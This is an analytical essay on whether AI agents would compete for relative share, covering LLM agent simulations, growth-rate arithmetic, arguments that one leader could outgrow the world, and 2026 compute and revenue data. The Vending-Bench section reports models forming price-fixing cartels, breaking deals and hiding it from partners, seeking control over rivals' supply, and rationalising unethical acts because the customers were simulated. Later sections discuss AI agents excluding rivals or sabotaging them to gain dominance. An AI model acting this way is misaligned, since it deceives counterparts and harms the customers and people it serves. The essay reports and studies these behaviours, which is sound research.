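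The study includes one run without attacks, but the researchers designed it to study reproduction. They switched off attacking and sharing, and they used only GPT-4o-mini because unrestricted population growth made larger models too expensive to run. The population grew exponentially for 200 steps. Most agents reproduced soon after they had enough resources, while a minority first built up larger reserves. The agents may have been starting to compete for share, or each may have reproduced regardless of how many descendants the others had. The researchers did not measure which was true. GPT-4o-mini did not attack in the two-agent trials, so it would be a poor choice for showing what changes when attacks become impossible.

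In a separate run with abundant food, GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly stopped moving once they had plenty of energy and the population had reached its limit, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring. The GPT-4.1-mini agents do not look like share maximizers, which would have had a reason to keep gathering food.

### When agents can only outearn each other

Vending-Bench Arena comes closer to a rivalry without destruction. It was created by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents as business operators and also made the single-player Vending-Bench 2. In that test, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year. In Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other. They compete through prices and deals, and the goal is to finish with as much money as possible.

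Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports five Arena runs with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Only Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, and it still finished last. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but GPT-5.5 never did. Because five runs is a small sample, Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of its 12 runs, and Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12.

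Cartels, in which rivals cooperate at their customers' expense, suggest that agents that can't eliminate each other may divide a market rather than fight over it. *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a forum post, describes an experiment in which three buyers and three sellers, all language models, traded for eight rounds with a channel for private messages. Every model tested used the channel to agree on minimum prices.

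These agreements did not always last. In a later Arena test, GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 to charge at least $2.15 for drinks that cost them $1.50, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Sol then cut its own price to $2.14.

An agent that cared only about its own bank balance would have made the same price cut as Sol, even though the cut looks like a bid for first place. If three machines charge $2.15 and split 300 customers equally, each business earns $65. If one charges a cent less and attracts everyone, it earns $192. Sol would have shown that it cared about its rivals' balances only if it had set a price that lowered its own profit in order to lower theirs by more.

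Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising the TechCrunch report. Opus 5 abandoned a deal with Kimi K3 and did not tell Kimi K3 for a week, while both competitors undercut it. Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). With only three models, this is weak evidence that breaking agreements is profitable.

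Some models also tried to control their competitors' businesses. Fable 5 planned to supply a rival with stock and described this as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." Opus 5 offered competitors bulk discounts if they followed its retail prices. These deals would give the supplier leverage over its rivals without any means of destroying them. They could also raise the supplier's own profits, so they don't show that either model valued leverage for its own sake.

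The models may behave differently when their actions harm real people. Fable 5 once reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of the simulation. It also called price-fixing unethical "even in a simulation", then proposed it in the same run. Andon Labs suggests that training rewards bad behaviour and that the model finds ways to rationalize it, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one evaluation.

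### A test of what happens when attack becomes impossible

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that removes agents' ability to destroy each other, holds everything else fixed, and measures whether they start competing for share instead. The Sugarscape study comes closest, but its run without attacks also removed sharing and did not measure concern for relative standing. Arena has no otherwise identical version in which the same models can attack.

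A better experiment could run one simulated world under three sets of rules, keeping the number of agents, the available food and the rules for trade the same. Under the first set, agents could kill rivals and take their resources. Under the second, they could steal but not kill, and under the third they could do neither. The second version would separate the effect of safe survival from the effect of secure holdings.

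At intervals, each agent would choose either 10 units for itself and 14 for a rival, or 8 for itself and 4 for the rival. An agent that wants only resources and has no reason to fear the rival takes the 10. An agent whose k is above 0.2 takes the 8. The researchers could vary the amounts to estimate k more precisely. They would also need a control in which the agent chooses between 10 and 8 units with no rival involved, to measure how often it picks the smaller amount by mistake.

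If agents take the 8 only when rivals can kill or steal, fear explains their concern for relative gains. If they still take it under the third set of rules, they have some other reason. The researchers should repeat the whole experiment with three versions of the instructions: one that gives no goal, one that rewards the amount of resources held, and one that rewards rank. Otherwise, a model that competes because it was told to win would appear to compete without being told.

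Such an experiment would need far more than six trials per condition, because distinguishing a 20 percent rate of competitive choices from a 10 percent rate takes about 200 independent trials per condition. It should also run for hundreds of rounds and let agents reinvest, since a small difference in growth hardly affects anyone's share in a short game. The Sugarscape agents could carry their notes forward for only three steps, so they had little basis for planning around a rival's long-term growth.

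Even then, a language model might compete because people in its training text do. Masumori and Ikegami think that models pick up survival habits from human writing, and models could pick up rivalry the same way. Comparing models before and after training against opponents would help separate what a model copied from what that training rewarded. The difference matters for predicting future agents, because developers may train them much more on competition than on human text.

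## How growth rates decide shares and whether a leader could outgrow everyone

An agent's share of all resources depends on how much it starts with and how its growth compares with everyone else's. If growth rates are constant, the agent with the highest rate eventually holds nearly everything, even if its advantage is small. If growth rates rise with size, an agent can pull ahead just by starting larger. Some writers think advanced AI will make larger economies grow faster than smaller ones. They disagree about whether rivals could keep up by trading with each other and copying the leader.

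### How a gap in growth rates changes shares

Suppose agents A and B grow at constant rates a and b. The logarithm of A's resources rises by a each year and the logarithm of B's rises by b, so the logarithm of their ratio rises by the difference:

ln(B/A) after t years = ln(B/A) at the start + (b − a) × t

These rates are continuous, meaning growth compounds at every instant, so a rate of 30 percent adds about 35 percent over a year.

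If A and B start as equals and grow at 20 and 30 percent a year, the natural logarithm of the ratio of B to A rises by 0.1 a year and reaches 2 after 20 years. B then has about 7.4 (e²) times as much as A, so B's share is 88 percent and A's is 12 percent.

Growth rates affect shares only through the gap between them. Rates of 1 and 11 percent would produce the same split after 20 years as rates of 20 and 30 percent, although both agents would be much poorer. If all growth became ten times faster, with rates of 200 and 300 percent, the split would take two years instead of 20.

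Shares change slowly while one agent is tiny. If B starts with 1 percent of the total and has the same ten-point advantage, it gains only about a tenth of a percentage point in the first year. It needs 46 years to reach half the total and another 46 to reach 99 percent. A rival that ignores B until the two are equal has therefore used half the time it had to respond.

### Selection for growth

With more than two agents, an agent gains share if it grows faster than the average growth rate, weighted by each agent's resources. This average tends to rise because the fastest growers hold a growing share of the resources. Suppose three agents start with equal resources and grow at 10, 20 and 30 percent a year. The average is 20 percent at first, so the middle agent's share is initially steady. After 20 years, the fastest agent has 87 percent of the total, the middle one 12 percent and the slowest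 less than 2 percent. The average has risen to about 28.5 percent, although each agent still grows at its original rate.

Biologists use the same equation, the replicator equation, to describe how fast-breeding types spread through a population. The equation doesn't require any agent to want a larger share. An agent might grow quickly because it values growth, because it is saving for a distant project, or because nobody gave it a reason to stop. An agent that doesn't care about its rivals can still end up with almost everything. Whether AI agents would compete for rank therefore matters less over long periods than in a short experiment.

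However, selection for faster growth takes time and room to grow. Suppose an agent starts with a millionth of all resources and grows at 30 percent a year, compounded continuously, while everyone else grows at 20 percent. It would take 138 years to reach half of the total, and by then total resources would have grown about two trillionfold. The Sun gives off only roughly a billion times the energy that reaches the Earth, according to Forethought, so the agents might run out of room to grow before the faster-growing one took over.

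It also matters whether the differences in growth persist. An agent that would rather spend its resources on something else can still reinvest more when it sees its share falling, and spend later. Selection would then favour agents willing to wait, and these could have many different goals.

### Saving and patience

Economists describe patience with a discount rate, the percentage by which a household values something less for each year it must wait. In 1928, Frank Ramsey conjectured that differences in patience would eventually split society into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level." Becker (1980) proved a version of this in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*.

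Households in Becker's model earn wages, own capital and choose how much to save. The more capital the economy has, the less an extra unit earns. Suppose the most patient household has a discount rate of 3 percent and everyone else's is 5 percent or more. While capital earns 4 percent, the patient household gains by saving, and the others prefer to spend what they own. Once its saving has pushed the return down to 3 percent, the patient household has no reason to add more capital. The economy can then stay as it is, with one household owning all the capital and the others spending all their wages.

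Becker showed that this is the only state in which nothing changes, but not that an economy would reach it. *On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) describes later examples in which it doesn't. In these examples, time passes in discrete steps, and wealth can move in cycles or even chaotically. In one, the most patient household keeps returning to zero capital. Mitra and Sorger prove that if time is continuous, as in Ramsey's own model, the most patient household owns everything after some finite time, however little it had at the start.

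Mitra and Sorger's proof assumes that households live forever, have fixed discount rates, foresee all future prices and cannot borrow. The first two assumptions may suit an AI agent better than a family, whose heirs can be less thrifty than its founder, but neither can foresee all future prices. Allowing borrowing would not help impatient households. Mitra and Sorger cite a 1982 result by Truman Bewley that without limits on borrowing, every household except the most patient eventually consumes nothing, because impatient households can spend their future wages in advance.

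An AI agent that lives on the computers and power stations it owns may earn no wages. Suppose such agents earn a constant return of 40 percent and have the logarithmic utility described earlier. Each then spends a fraction of its holdings every year equal to its discount rate. If A's discount rate is 20 percent and B's is 10, A grows at 20 percent and B at 30, as in the first example. A gets richer every year because the return here doesn't fall as capital accumulates, but it loses most of its share within 20 years to B, which differs only in being more patient.

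### When capital no longer needs workers

A constant return on capital would be new, because capital has so far needed workers. A firm with nine drivers gets little from a tenth truck. As a society accumulates capital, each unit earns less and labour becomes more valuable, which limits how much richer the owners of capital can become than everyone else.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that full automation would remove this limit. The economist Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a future in which machines can do all the work, since new machines would stay useful without people to run them.

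Their account of the past has good support. The elasticity of substitution measures how readily firms replace labour with capital, and Piketty's spiral requires a value above one. Brian Albrecht points out in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates are well below one. The claim about the future rests on theory, because nobody has observed a fully automated economy.

In such an economy, Trammell and Patel expect inequality to stabilise only if everyone pays the same tax rate, suffers no shocks to their wealth, saves at the same rate and earns the same return. They doubt that people would save equally or earn equal returns. Large investors can spread the cost of good advice over more money and buy into private companies closed to small investors. Private companies' share of US corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent in recent figures. If returns rise with wealth,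 the richest investor's wealth grows fastest.

Attitudes to risk also affect who ends up with the capital. The Kelly rule sets the stake that maximises the expected logarithm of an investor's wealth. For a repeated bet that doubles the stake with a probability of 60 percent and otherwise loses it, that stake is 20 percent of current wealth, which produces long-run growth of about 2 percent per bet. An investor who stakes half each time typically loses about 3 percent per bet, even though the average gain is 10 percent. An agent with linear utility would stake everything each time, and would have a 0.6 percent chance of having anything left after ten bets.

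If everyone saves at the same rate and has the same opportunities, investors who roughly follow the Kelly rule almost certainly end up with nearly everything. Selection would therefore tend to remove the linear gamblers, who were hard to satisfy with a fixed division. But Trammell and Patel note that an investor who is far behind has a reason to take unusually large risks, because they have no other hope of catching up, even though they would probably go bust.

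If machines can replace workers, poor countries would also lose one way of catching up. Over roughly the past 75 years, they have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and methods that made their underused workers more productive. A country with many workers and little capital would no longer have this advantage. Trammell and Patel expect countries' incomes per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they start with.

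One reader of the essay argues that AI systems would probably end up owning this capital, because they would understand new forms of capital better than people do, and that the human share would fall to about zero. This would change who wins, but saving would still affect shares in the same way. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains more generally that economic arguments about AI tend to leave key assumptions unstated, some of them false or even absurd.

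The argument that a leader could outgrow everyone assumes that owners keep what they own. Trammell and Patel think governments could limit inequality with a progressive tax on capital, but that governments would have to coordinate internationally because owners could move new investment elsewhere. No one could impose such a tax on AI agents with no authority above them. The agents' holdings would also have to keep earning a high return, which becomes harder once resources run short. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of income at about 5 percent today, but expect it to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories fill the world.

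### Growth that speeds up with size

Tom Davidson, writing for Forethought, claims that a leader could outgrow everyone else even if its rivals were just as patient. He imagines a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI and robots that can do the mental and physical work people do now. An economy could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce more output. Together with the feedback loops that economies already have, this could make growth superexponential, meaning that the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

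He illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t), where Y0 is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times the economy's current size, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. The table shows two economies with starting sizes of 2 and 1 when k is 0.01.

| Year | Leader's size | Leader's growth rate | Rival's size | Rival's growth rate | Leader's share |
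|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2% | 1 | 1% | 67% |
| 20 | 3.3 | 3.3% | 1.25 | 1.25% | 73% |
| 40 | 10 | 10% | 1.7 | 1.7% | 86% |
| 48 | 50 | 50% | 1.9 | 1.9% | 96% |

The rival always reaches a given size 50 years after the leader does, but the ratio of their sizes rises as growth speeds up. Davidson gives a more realistic case in which the leader starts out 50 percent larger. At today's growth of about 3 percent, this is a lead of 14 years. If economies eventually double every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times as large as its rival.

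The equation makes the leader infinitely large in year 50, so growth must slow before then, and the leader's final share depends on when it does. If both economies in the example stopped growing in year 20, or grew at the same rate from then on, the leader's share would have risen by only six percentage points. Davidson thinks mature technology could double both mental labour and physical infrastructure within weeks, which would be fast enough for the leader to outgrow everyone else, but nobody has built anything close to this.

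Superexponential growth also changes which agents selection favours. If growth rates are constant, a fast grower can start with a millionth of all resources and still win, given enough time and room. In Davidson's equation, an economy that starts at a hundredth of the leader's size can overtake it only if its constant k is more than a hundred times as large. Size can therefore protect the leader from rivals with better methods, unless those methods are far better.

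### Trade and the 50 percent threshold

Davidson considers several objections, starting with trade. An economy's growth depends on all the inputs it can use, including those it buys from abroad. If countries trade extensively, each one's growth depends on the size of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off while the other countries kept trading with each other, they would outgrow it. With k at 0.01 and starting sizes of 1 and 3, the US share would fall from 25 percent to less than 5 percent in 30 years.

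The leader therefore needs more than half of world output before it can manage on its own. Davidson thinks the United States or China might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1 percent in 1500 to 8 percent in 1900. If AI similarly raised the ratio of US output to everyone else's from 1:3 to 8:3, the US share would be about 73 percent. Britain is a weak basis for a forecast, because it is only one case, started from a very small share and took four centuries. A coalition wouldn't need such a rise, since by Davidson's rough figures the United States and its main allies already produce just over half of world output.

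Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of output could instead bargain its way to more than half, because its share would shrink towards zero if the talks failed, leaving it little leverage. The others could offer a deal that keeps everyone's share constant, and the country would have little reason to refuse.

### Breaking off trade

A country with more than half of world output may still be unable to do without trade. Semiconductor production, for example, involves many essential steps in different countries, and the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines. A leader that cut off trade would have to rediscover much of the knowledge these steps require. Davidson supposes that a sudden break might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level, but argues that the leader would still have more than half of what was left and could grow from there. It might instead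 decouple gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get terms that preserve its lead.

His reply assumes that both sides lose the same proportion. If the leader has 60 units and the rest of the world has 40, and the leader loses two thirds while the others lose half, each side is left with 20 units and the leader's advantage is gone. To keep its advantage, the leader would have to be not much more dependent on trade than its rivals.

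Davidson also argues that the loss would be brief, since an economy that doubles every year or every week soon recovers. In his equation, the recovery time depends heavily on when the break happens. If the leader in the table fell to a third of its size, it would need 100 years to recover if the fall came in year 0, but four if it came in year 48. A leader that wanted to break away would do better to wait until growth was very fast, as long as trade hadn't helped its rivals overtake it in the meantime.

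### Copying the leader

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is technological diffusion, in which others copy technology that the leader had to discover. Japan and later China grew faster than the United States for long periods by adopting methods that already existed. AI developers copy each other too. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better with more computing power to work through a problem.

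Copying can stop a leader from outgrowing its rival indefinitely. Suppose the leader's own research gives it a growth advantage of ten percentage points a year, but copying lets the rival close a fifth of the gap between the natural logarithms of their resources each year. The gap stops growing at 0.5, where copying closes 0.1 a year and offsets the leader's advantage, and the leader's share stays at about 62 percent. If the rival closes only a fiftieth of the gap each year, the leader ends up with more than 99 percent. When growth is superexponential, the leader's advantage keeps rising, so copying has to keep getting faster to hold the shares steady.

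Davidson expects a lot of diffusion unless somebody makes a large effort to prevent it. If US companies had the best AI, they could earn a great deal by selling its services to German companies, which have factories and workers the AI could use. Many of the new robots would then be built in Germany. Each sale would make both the US seller and the German buyer richer, but other German companies would also learn from it how the technology works. The seller has no reason to take this into account, even though it reduces the US share of future output. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the country richer in the short run.

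Davidson doubts that today's United States would try to outgrow the rest of the world, because its companies compete with each other and many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He thinks an attempt would be more likely if a small group seized power, or if the United States and its allies sought to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending existing export controls on AI chips. He still thinks the leading country could probably outgrow the world if it tried, but he is least certain about this part of his argument.

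### Who gets excluded next

Davidson's last objection is that the winning bloc could itself split. Suppose 100 people each control 1 percent of output. If 51 of them trade only with each other, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. If the smallest possible majority broke away each time, the bloc would eventually shrink to two people. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc.

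Suppose three agents hold 35, 33 and 32 percent of all resources. Any two could together outgrow the third, but the larger of the two could then outgrow the smaller. If the smaller agent in each pair foresees this, it has a reason not to join the other, so all three may keep trading.

Davidson suggests several ways this restraint could fail. People might take the risk anyway, as they do when they stage coups. A shared ideology could hold the bloc together, and its members might be confident that no similar cause would split them later. They might use AI to make binding commitments never to exclude each other. Or the bloc could be a single country whose government prevents any part from breaking away. He finds the possibilities involving ideology and government the most convincing.

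Binding commitments could matter more among AI agents than among people because, as Trammell and Patel note, AI systems may find it much easier to commit to a policy. That could support a universal agreement to keep trading, but it could also let 51 out of 100 agents exclude the other 49 without fearing that they would later turn on each other.

### Could one company do it?

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI, which would give it nearly all of the world's mental labour. It would then have to build more physical capital than everyone else combined before a rival caught up. He estimates the world's stock of productive capital at $400 trillion, about four times world output, so the company couldn't simply buy it.

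Suppose the leader acquires $1 trillion of capital that can build more of itself, such as robots and factories, nine months before its monopoly ends. Assume, here and in the table, that the rest of the world's capital stays at $400 trillion. If the leader's capital doubles every month, it grows to $512 trillion and overtakes the rest of the world. The result is very sensitive to the doubling time, as the table shows.

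| Doubling time | Company's capital after nine months | Time to reach $400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion | 8.6 months |
| 3 months | $8 trillion | 26 months |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion | 8.6 years |

Davidson estimated that capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, which would leave the company with less than half a percent of the total. He later decided that this was the wrong moment to consider, because AI systems might first improve AI software very quickly by doing the research themselves. The company would then start building with much more capable AI. He now considers the scenario more plausible than before, though still unlikely.

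Acceleration would help as well. One commenter pointed out that if capital's doubling time started at 2.4 months and halved with every three doublings, the company would complete nine doublings in about nine months. The company would still have to keep governments from intervening, and governments would have strong reasons to intervene because industrial capacity on this scale could produce weapons.

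A company should find diffusion easier to control than a country would, because it can decide as a whole which sales would help its rivals catch up.

### How long a lead would have to last

Davidson and his commenters disagreed about how long a leader would need to stay ahead. Kokotajlo (2019) had argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that a short lead might be enough. He claimed that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could sometimes have conquered the world. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage.

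Kokotajlo thought that such leads could survive because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, but still took four more years to make its own. He also thought that investors or governments might fund a leading AI project for years without making it sell its discoveries. His historical evidence is about fleets and aircraft, so it is more relevant to winning wars than to outgrowing a rival.

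He later found that in this argument he had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose a leader has 100 secret ideas, and its rivals gain 100 ideas a year from their own work and public research. The leader is one year ahead. If everyone's research becomes ten times faster, the rivals gain 100 ideas in about five weeks, so the same lead in ideas puts the leader only five weeks ahead. To stay a year ahead, it would need 1,000 secret ideas. This is difficult if most of its progress comes from public research that its rivals can also use.

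A commenter nevertheless applied the point about slow leaks to Davidson's essay, arguing that if a country advances 100 times faster than normal while human engineers elsewhere still take months or years to copy its products, the copies will be obsolete before they are finished. Davidson replied that AI would speed up copying too, and that copying should be easier than inventing because a copier can start by examining a finished product.

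Davidson and the commenter had been imagining different rivals. The commenter was thinking of people without comparable AI, and accepted that copying might speed up almost as much as invention if other countries had AI of similar quality. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead could be a very large advantage while AI software was improving quickly, but thought others might still catch up if that improvement slowed and building robots and factories then took many years.

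The remaining disagreement was largely about how fast physical capital could double. A company with $1 trillion in capital and a six-month lead would need to double its capital about every three weeks to reach $400 trillion before the lead ran out. The commenter thought there was more than a 5 percent chance that superintelligent AI could develop something like self-replicating nanotechnology in under three months. Davidson agreed with that figure but was more doubtful about very fast industrial growth in general. He also expected companies such as ASML to demand a large share of the profits, since they could wait and sell to a second AI developer instead. The commenter replied that the leader might buy such companies, work around them or sabotage its rivals. Agents with secure holdings could resist some of these tactics but could still lose their suppliers to a higher bidder.

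### From countries to AI agents

The rule for shares applies to AI agents as much as to countries, because it is arithmetic. The results about saving should also apply if agents can keep what they accumulate and have stable preferences, though nobody knows how patient such agents would be. Differences in patience might last longer among agents than among families, since agents need not die or divide their wealth among heirs.

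The argument from superexponential growth applies to AI agents only if each agent's growth depends mainly on its own resources. If all agents buy from the same factories and use the same public research, they grow with the economy they share, and a large agent has no automatic advantage. The 50 percent threshold therefore applies to whichever group of agents can cut itself off from the others. Such a group could be spread across many countries, and so could a single agent's hardware.

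Several of the forces that help countries catch up depend on people. Poor countries have had underused workers, governments can tax foreign companies that build in their territory, and competing companies sell technology that their government might prefer not to export. An agent made of many copies with the same goals would have no such internal conflicts. It would resemble Davidson's company more than his country, and would probably find it easier to refuse a sale that helped a rival. How much it would lose by breaking off trade would depend on how much it still relied on human suppliers, and the loss might become small once its own machines could make everything it needed.

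Copying could also work much faster between AI agents than between countries. Japan needed decades to adopt foreign methods, but an agent that obtained a rival's weights could run the same model as soon as it had enough hardware. Secure holdings offer little protection against this, because weights can be copied without being removed. The leader could lose its software advantage while keeping every machine it owned, and the agents' shares would then depend mainly on how much hardware and energy each had.

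## Whether leads in compute and energy last today

No AI agent owns a data centre or buys electricity for its own purposes, so the closest evidence on whether leads last comes from companies and states. The company with the best AI model usually loses first place within months. Anthropic recently overtook OpenAI in reported revenue, despite having started the year with less compute. Leads in hardware have lasted longer. Five American companies own most of the world's AI chips, and their combined share has grown.

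### How a lead could feed itself

A company with more compute can train better models and serve more customers. Better models attract revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, and they can also help the company's researchers improve the next models faster. In its March 2026 funding announcement, OpenAI described lasting access to computing power as an advantage that compounds, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2026), though it was also raising money to buy more.

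As with the economies compared earlier, the loop raises the leader's share only if the leader grows by a higher percentage than its rivals. The loop can also stop working, because money buys little compute if chip factories are fully booked, memory chips are scarce, or a finished building has no permit or power connection. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) reported that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen by about 30 percent that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Investors may also stop lending. Rivals may copy the leader's methods, which was Davidson's most serious worry about his own argument.

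Anthropic's experience suggests that a company short of compute can still get it, but on worse terms. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026, after a profit the quarter before. It attributed the loss partly to $5 billion of computing capacity under short-term commitments, which cost more than comparable capacity under multi-year agreements.

### Who owns the compute and who uses it

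Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could perform the same number of operations per second. The table gives the estimates for December 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
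| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first. Assuming new chips take about three months to install, 16 million H100-equivalents were operating worldwide. The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million, well under half of that total.

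Ownership looks very different, because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter. Chinese companies had just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and their share had been falling. These figures classify compute by the owner's nationality rather than its location, and American companies often build data centres abroad.

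A developer that rents its compute could lose it if the owner refuses to renew the contract. So far, however, owners have been willing to supply their competitors. In 2026, xAI (now SpaceXAI) agreed to rent Anthropic its whole Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone equalled roughly half the compute xAI had been using a few months earlier. Google also competes with Anthropic, but rents it chips and has agreed to buy its shares. A company that profits from a rival's growth has less reason to hold the rival back.

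Figures on electricity are less complete, because OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its capacity over several years. It used about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic's figure at 1.4 gigawatts then. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would leave them roughly level.

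The largest individual data centres have not stayed largest for long either. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power capacity at one data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, and its holders have included sites belonging to SpaceXAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. At these rates, a record holder that stopped building would have half the record capacity within a year.

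### Who pays for the growth

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts their plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion. Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. None of the four is outspending the others by enough to gain a large lead quickly.

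Some of the companies have begun to invest more cash than their businesses bring in. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Google, Meta and Amazon all had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. The four companies lost about $900 billion of market value in a single day after publishing their results. The simple loop also leaves out a problem for Google, which is that people who read its AI answers click on fewer links. Growth in its search revenue fell from 19 percent in the first quarter to 12 percent in the third. Its cloud revenue more than doubled over the year, so AI is weakening the business that has paid for Google's chips while building up another that might pay for them.

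The companies have mostly kept to their plans anyway. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that they are issuing unprecedented amounts of debt and selling shares to pay for data centres. Bank of America expects the largest cloud companies to invest $1.16 trillion in 2027 and to end that year with a combined cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's summary of Financial Times reporting, *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. The 2027 figure would exceed Amazon's planned spending for 2026, so a company with enough backing can still try to join the leaders.

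OpenAI depends on investors even more heavily. It had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*. Anthropic is closer to covering its costs but has committed to spend much more. Its purchase commitments and leases total about $901 billion, of which $71 billion falls due in the year after September 2026. At its third-quarter rate, its revenue would be $68 billion a year. Revenue helps both companies grow mainly because it leads investors to expect more, so a loss of investor confidence could interrupt their growth even while customers kept buying.

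### How long leads have lasted

Epoch's Capabilities Index combines many tests of AI models into one score. GPT-4 held first place for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest run, at just over three months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for 16 days.

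These are leads of individual models, and a company's new model can overtake its own previous one. Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. OpenAI made all of these except Gemini 2.5 Pro, so only two of the four changes in first place were between companies. Seven weeks therefore underestimates how long a company stays ahead.

The gaps between the leading models are also small. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led by three points.

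A second test, revenue, gives stronger evidence against the idea that compute leads sustain themselves. OpenAI was earning $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024, while Anthropic earned $386 million in the whole year. Anthropic's revenue then rose to $4.6 billion in 2025 and overtook OpenAI's in the second quarter of 2026.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
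| First | $4.7 billion | about $5.7 billion | 45% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third | $17 billion | $10 billion | 63% |

Anthropic's second-quarter figure comes from its share prospectus, as reported in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Subtracting it from the half-year total gives the first-quarter figure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. The two earlier OpenAI figures follow from the growth rate in that article and the 18 percent second-quarter growth reported in Business Today's *OpenAI’s revenue hits $10 billion, but its losses are still staggering*.

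Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a cloud company sells access to Claude, Anthropic records the full price of certain sales and treats the cloud company's cut as a cost. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. This difference could change the date at which Anthropic passed OpenAI, but to eliminate Anthropic's third-quarter lead, it would have to account for about $7 billion of Anthropic's $17 billion. It matters less for growth rates, since each company's figures are comparable with its own earlier ones.

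Anthropic kept its lead in the third quarter, but its share stopped rising because OpenAI began growing about as fast. Anthropic grew by about 47 percent from the previous quarter and OpenAI by nearly 50 percent.

OpenAI did not stay ahead in revenue, even though Anthropic had about two thirds as much compute at the end of 2025. Revenue does seem to have brought in more compute. As Anthropic's sales grew, its spending on compute reportedly doubled, from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. A company can apparently enter the loop with a popular product and rent the hardware afterwards, as long as someone is willing to supply it.

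### How far behind the followers are

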